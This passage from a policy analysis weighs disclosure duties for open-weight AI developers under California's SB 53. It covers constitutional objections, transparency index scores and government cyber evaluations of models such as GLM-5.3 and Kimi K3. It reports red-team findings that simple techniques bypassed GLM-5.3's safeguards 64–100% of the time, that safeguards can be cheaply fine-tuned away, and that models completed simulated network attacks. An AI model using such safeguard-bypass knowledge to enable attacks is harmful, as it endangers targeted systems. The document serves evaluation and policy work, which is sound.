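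Some critics suspect that closed developers want rules on open models for commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. The Trump adviser David Sacks has warned of regulatory capture. But secrecy can also help incumbents. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations asked the White House in September to publish its testing framework, which officials had shown mainly to large companies. The organizations argued that keeping it secret entrenched the biggest labs.

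Advocates of open models also worry that regulation will discourage American releases and leave the field to China. Ramaswamy and Perault state that 80% of developers building with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, and they think early talk in Washington of restrictions probably contributed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, agrees that restrictions would push developers toward foreign tools, but instead attributes China's lead to a strategy of winning users from American companies that keep their best models closed.

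Neither article shows that a duty to publish a risk report has stopped a release. Such a duty could still put American companies at a disadvantage if states enforced it only against them. The disadvantage would be small for a large company that already writes the report, but larger if having to publish bad test results made the company reluctant to release the model.

### Constitutional objections

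The legal objection most specific to open weights concerns interstate commerce. Courts have inferred limits on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states. Perault and Ramaswamy explain that a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states or regulate commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. It also may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits, a test courts call Pike balancing, after a 1970 case.

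In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The Court emphasized that farmers could follow California's rules everywhere, run a separate operation for California, or stop selling there.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that an open-weight developer cannot keep a downloaded model out of a state, even with a license that forbids use there, and cannot limit a safety report to the risks in one state. If the model is free, the developer also cannot cover the cost by raising its price.

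The first choice remains, and it is fairly easy for a publication duty because a developer can post one report that meets California's requirements and serves readers everywhere else. The objection is much stronger against a rule that lets one state block a release, because the developer would have to withhold the weights from the whole country. Perault and Ramaswamy raised this possibility about New York's original bill, which the state has since rewritten along the lines of SB 53.

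*Ross* also makes their case harder. The Court rejected the argument that compliance costs alone make a burden excessive, and three justices would have abolished Pike balancing. But six justices wanted to keep it, and some courts still strike down laws that control conduct in other states, as a federal appeals court did in 2025 with a Minnesota law on insulin prices. A developer in Austin could argue that California has no authority to make it publish a report about tests its staff ran in Texas.

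The other objection is that a disclosure law compels a company to speak, which can violate the First Amendment. Perault and Ramaswamy cite recent cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against disclosure laws for social media companies. Bommasani and colleagues answer that courts are more likely to uphold a mandate if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the disclosure is not "unduly burdensome."

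By that standard, SB 53's requirements to state a model's release date and languages look safe. The summaries of catastrophic risk it requires are more open to challenge because they involve judgment, although the law lets each company choose the tests and thresholds it describes. This objection doesn't justify treating open-weight developers differently, because a court that accepted it would have to excuse closed developers from the same disclosures.

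Licensing the release of weights raises a separate First Amendment question because it would let the government stop a developer from publishing, whereas a disclosure law makes the developer publish more. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. If courts decided that weights are speech, a license requirement would be hard to defend, but a state could still try to require a factual report alongside the weights. If they decided that weights are not speech, the developer could still object to having to write the report.

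### The case for stricter duties before an open release

Supporters of stricter duties argue that a mistake with open weights is harder to correct because nobody can recall them once they are released. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that users can also often strip out the safeguards with little effort. Hedlin's own conclusion is that the United States should make developing safer open models a national priority.

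*Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the clearest recent case for treating open releases more strictly. It proposes tiered release, in which developers assess a model's risks and then decide how open to make it. Earlier proposals went further. AI Frontiers describes bills in Congress that would have allowed open-source release only for low-risk frontier models with a license. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for heavy obligations on open models, according to Ramaswamy and Perault, who opposed them.

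If users can remove a model's safeguards, an assessment also needs to consider modified versions. A developer might find that its model refuses every request for help with a weapon, but this result is of little use if someone can remove the refusals in an afternoon. Testing a copy without safeguards would give a better idea of the worst case, though it would not cover every modification, since nobody can predict all the ways people will train a model after release.

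Anthropic's stated position is closer to equal treatment, though people often place the company in this camp. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that open models potentially pose a higher risk because developers have so little control over them after release. But he opposed banning them and asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. On this view, the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit if testing slowed open competitors. Masnick accuses the company of opposing a ban in name while seeking to ban what makes open models useful.

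Opponents of stricter duties accept that releasing weights is irreversible but dispute how much this matters. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* emphasizes that a person who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon also needs expertise, materials and a laboratory. Closed models can provide much of the same written help, and foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), from New America's Open Technology Institute, praised similar reasoning about marginal risk.

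The signatories of the NVIDIA letter add that defenders need access to models as capable as those attackers use. Amodei doubts this holds for biology, where an attacker might weaponize a virus quickly while a defense takes years to build and distribute. Who is right depends on what a particular model can do, not only on how it is released.

Another reply is that the government cannot usefully test something that will keep changing. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the federal testing exemption by arguing that a closed model is a defined product, while an open one "begins a different life once published." But an open model is just as well defined the day before its release, when only the developer has a copy. MacCarthy adds that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them,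 and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

MacCarthy would go beyond testing and ban models that fail. Critics object that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. Enforcing a ban there would make a model harder to find but not eliminate it, and MacCarthy concedes that regulating foreign companies and data centers would require international cooperation.

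### The Manhattan Institute's proposal

People who want more open models can also favor conditions on release. In October 2026, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a trade with the leading American labs. The labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Any lab that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions passed independent risk evaluations.

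The conservative think tank argues that American open releases are too irregular for developers to plan around. Regular releases would let many hosting companies compete to run the same American model, pushing prices toward the cost of computing. Chinese open models now win largely on price because of this kind of competition.

The proposal would require participating labs to release a model openly, but only after an outside evaluator had approved it. Advocates of stricter duties support the same main condition, but the proposal aims for more releases. A lab that did not want the antitrust protection would not have to take part. Congress would have to decide separately whether to make the evaluators' findings public.

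### Which arguments bear on publication

The argument that weights do not show what a developer tested is directly about publication, as are the objections that outside scrutiny makes the developer's account less necessary, that reports cost small companies too much, and that states may not compel developers to publish them. The cost objection mainly affects where legislators should set the threshold, and the compelled-speech objection would excuse closed developers too. Outside scrutiny and the dormant Commerce Clause are the main grounds for a disclosure law to treat open weights differently.

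The permanence of a release and the ease of removing safeguards are reasons to test a model first, or perhaps to restrict it, but they have little bearing on who should see the results. Developers' inability to monitor users is mainly an objection to liability for misuse and to duties to trace or shut down copies. Warnings about losing ground to China are mostly arguments against bans, and they count against a disclosure duty only to the extent that it deters releases.

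## Where the positions part, and the evidence

Advocates of equal, lighter and stricter duties disagree about four things that evidence could help settle: how much open-weight developers already publish, how much risk their releases add, whether a report stays accurate once other people modify the model, and what disclosure duties cost and who must comply with them. The evidence is fairly good on published documents and cyber risk, but mostly indirect on cost and enforcement.

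### Do open-weight developers already publish enough?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, based on each company's flagship model of May 2025. Two team members scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Seven companies filled in their own reports. The team compiled reports for the other six, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and gave all 13 a chance to correct their scores.

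Five of the companies had open-weight flagships: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs. They averaged about 50 points, compared with about 35 for the eight closed developers. Much of that lead comes from IBM, whose score of 95 is the highest in the index's three years. Without IBM, the open average falls to about 39. Some points also come automatically with an open release. One item is whether the weights are public, and anyone who has the weights can work out the model's size and architecture.

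The open developers' lead is largest on facts about the model. On average they satisfied 80% of the items on model information, compared with 13% for closed developers. On risks the averages were 40% and 28%. On mitigations, meaning safeguards and evidence that they work, closed developers did better, by 40% to 32%. The averages hide large differences between companies:

| Company | Flagship weights | Model information | Risks | Mitigations |
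|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | Closed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| xAI | Closed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only four of the 13 companies tested their flagship model for risks before release and published the results at release. Two were open developers (AI21 Labs and IBM) and two were closed (Anthropic and OpenAI). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025, were not among the four. According to Stanford University (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with the model card for its closed Gemini 2.5.

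Open weights reliably come with facts about the model but not with the safety-test results that SB 53 requires of large developers, which supports the case for equal duties. The index does not show that open developers are worse than closed ones as a group.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a year old and predates SB 53. It reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, did not respond to the index team, and NVIDIA and Microsoft declined to take part. OpenAI's score is for a closed model, o3, because its open-weight gpt-oss came out later.

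Documentation can differ substantially between releases. The model card for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, assessed the model against OpenAI's own thresholds for dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also covered versions that OpenAI had deliberately trained for misuse.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a year later and published its scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of skill at attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The scores measure the model's capability but do not show whether its safeguards work or what someone could make it do with more training.

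Published scores can also mislead even when they are accurate. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind the best US models by DeepSeek's figures, but CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark, so the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public.

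DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look more capable. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so a developer reporting on dangerous capabilities could just as easily choose ones that make its model look harmless. This is a reason to want common tests or outside checks for both open and closed developers.

A new edition of the index could show how much more companies disclose when the law requires it. It would need to cover the open models of 2026 and compare companies that must now publish risk summaries under SB 53 with companies below the law's thresholds.

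### How much risk do open releases add?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

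The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

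UK AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. The networks also have no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But the institute did little to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. A full attempt at the attack also cost less with the open models, at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus.

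US government tests gave similar results for hacking and somewhat longer gaps for general ability. To measure general ability, CAISI fits a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, so that a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then measures the gap by finding when US models first reached a Chinese model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the newer Chinese model.

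| Open-weight model | What the evaluators measured | Closed model it resembled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

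In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made an unusually large jump in hacking ability. UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its July estimate whether open models would soon match them.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that month, did not. The two governments tested it together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models achieved it on 20 on average.

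GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview a few weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could also build complete, working software attacks on its own. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. If the two models are comparable, the defenders' head start lasted about four months. They used that head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

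Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits from such a comparison. But they cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model it had tested. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

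The larger difference between GLM-5.3 and its closed rivals was in safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Closed models could already do much of what GLM-5.3 could do, so its marginal risk came mainly from giving anyone access to those abilities without effective controls.

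Some attackers use open models. Hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. They reportedly used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. But this doesn't show that the attack would have failed without an open model, since the hackers might have misused a closed one instead.

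These findings support stricter treatment only for an open model that is far better at hacking than every other open model. Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, an American model weaker than GLM-5.3 would add little cyber risk. A duty that depended on test results would fit this evidence better than one that depended on open weights.

The cyber results don't cover biology. Settling the question would take similar comparisons for biological weapons, and incident reports that identify the model an attacker used and include the results of testing whether closed models would have refused the same requests.

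### Can a report describe a model that others will modify?

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss suggests that it can, within limits. Alongside the model card, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which examined how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled, well-funded attacker retrained it. OpenAI trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with closed models and other open models.

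The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. They may have slightly outperformed existing open models in biology, but they did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

A report of what a model can do without its safeguards is more useful to the public than a report that the model refuses harmful requests.

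A worst-case estimate can still become outdated. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training," the later stages of training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2's weights. Another company with enough skill and computing power might have done the same with the public weights.

If Z.ai had published a report in June on GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, the report would have correctly described a model with about the hacking ability of Opus 4.6. It would not have shown that more training could bring the model close to Mythos Preview. To discover this, a developer has to try to add dangerous skills as well as remove safeguards, as OpenAI did.

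As a precaution, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It worked with vetted security partners during that time. The delay may have improved the released version, but the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the controls would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

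Kimi K3 did not need to be modified to attempt attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that its safeguards did not stop it when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and that Moonshot then released the weights under a custom license.

The objection that developers cannot know what others will do with their models is a weak argument against reports at release, but it is a good reason to date the results, state how much effort went into modifying the model, and treat the findings as provisional. SB 53 does not require developers to test modified versions, so they can comply without providing the most important information about an open release.

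Researchers could check worst-case estimates against the most dangerous modified versions that people later produce. People have had time to modify gpt-oss since its weights became public in August 2025. If OpenAI's estimate has held, the case for requiring worst-case tests would be stronger. If modified versions have gone far beyond the estimate, the tests would be less useful for deciding whether to release a model.

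### What do the duties cost, and whom do they bind?

The transparency index offers some indirect evidence on cost. Companies had four weeks to answer all 100 items and could ask for two more weeks. AI21 Labs and Writer, both startups, scored 66 and 72, well above Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. Wan and colleagues found that established technology companies scored somewhat higher than startups on average, but that a company's own choices mattered much more than its size.

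One company told the team that it was too busy to prepare a report. The exercise also leaves out costs that a law would add, such as legal review and penalties for false statements. Publishing a bad test result could help someone sue the company, and Wan and colleagues suggest this as one reason companies report less about risks than about capabilities. A small developer could therefore manage the writing but still find the legal exposure expensive. This supports revenue thresholds like SB 53's, but not an exemption for large open-weight developers.

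Some developers, including Z.ai with GLM-5.3 and Anthropic with Mythos Preview, have delayed or limited a release because of what they learned about the model. A duty to publish such findings could add to the pressure to do so, but it could also discourage companies from looking for alarming results.

Disclosure rules have at least affected what companies write. Wan and colleagues point out that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, matching a category in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. They did not think the code had yet made companies more transparent overall. A better test of SB 53 would be whether, since January 2026, companies near its thresholds have released models later, kept weights private or stopped training just short of 10^26 operations.

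The hardest problem for equal duties is enforcing them against Chinese developers. Chinese companies made GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each of which set a new high for hacking ability among open models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that such models are widely used across the American economy, partly because they are cheap and easy to customize. Much of that use is hard to track because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

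SB 53's definitions don't depend on a developer's nationality. But to collect a penalty from a Chinese company, California would need a court with jurisdiction over the company and assets it could seize. Collecting would be easier from a company with American subsidiaries and customers than from one that only posts files on a hosting site.

California might not be able to tell whether the law applies, because only two of the 13 companies in the index, IBM and Writer, disclosed how much computing power they used for the final training run of their flagship model.

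Federal trade restrictions do not fill this gap. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans can export to a company. The listing does not stop Americans from downloading the models Z.ai gives away.

Critics of equal duties are therefore right that the burden may fall mainly on American companies, even under a law that treats everyone alike. Exempting American open-weight developers would remove that imbalance, but the public would get less information about American models and no more about Chinese ones.

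American law can more easily reach the companies that host or use Chinese models. The committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and titled one group of their recommendations "Know What Is Running." Requiring companies to record which models they use would show where the models are, but not how the original developer tested them.

The government can also produce some of the missing documentation itself. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud computers and published the results within weeks. It did not need DeepSeek's help because the weights were public. Such tests have the same limits as other outside scrutiny, but they would be more useful if they covered every leading open model soon after release, including those whose developers publish little.

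The first attempt to enforce SB 53 against a foreign developer would show how far the law reaches. If a Chinese company published a transparency report to keep its American customers, that would be evidence that the law can work without a lawsuit.
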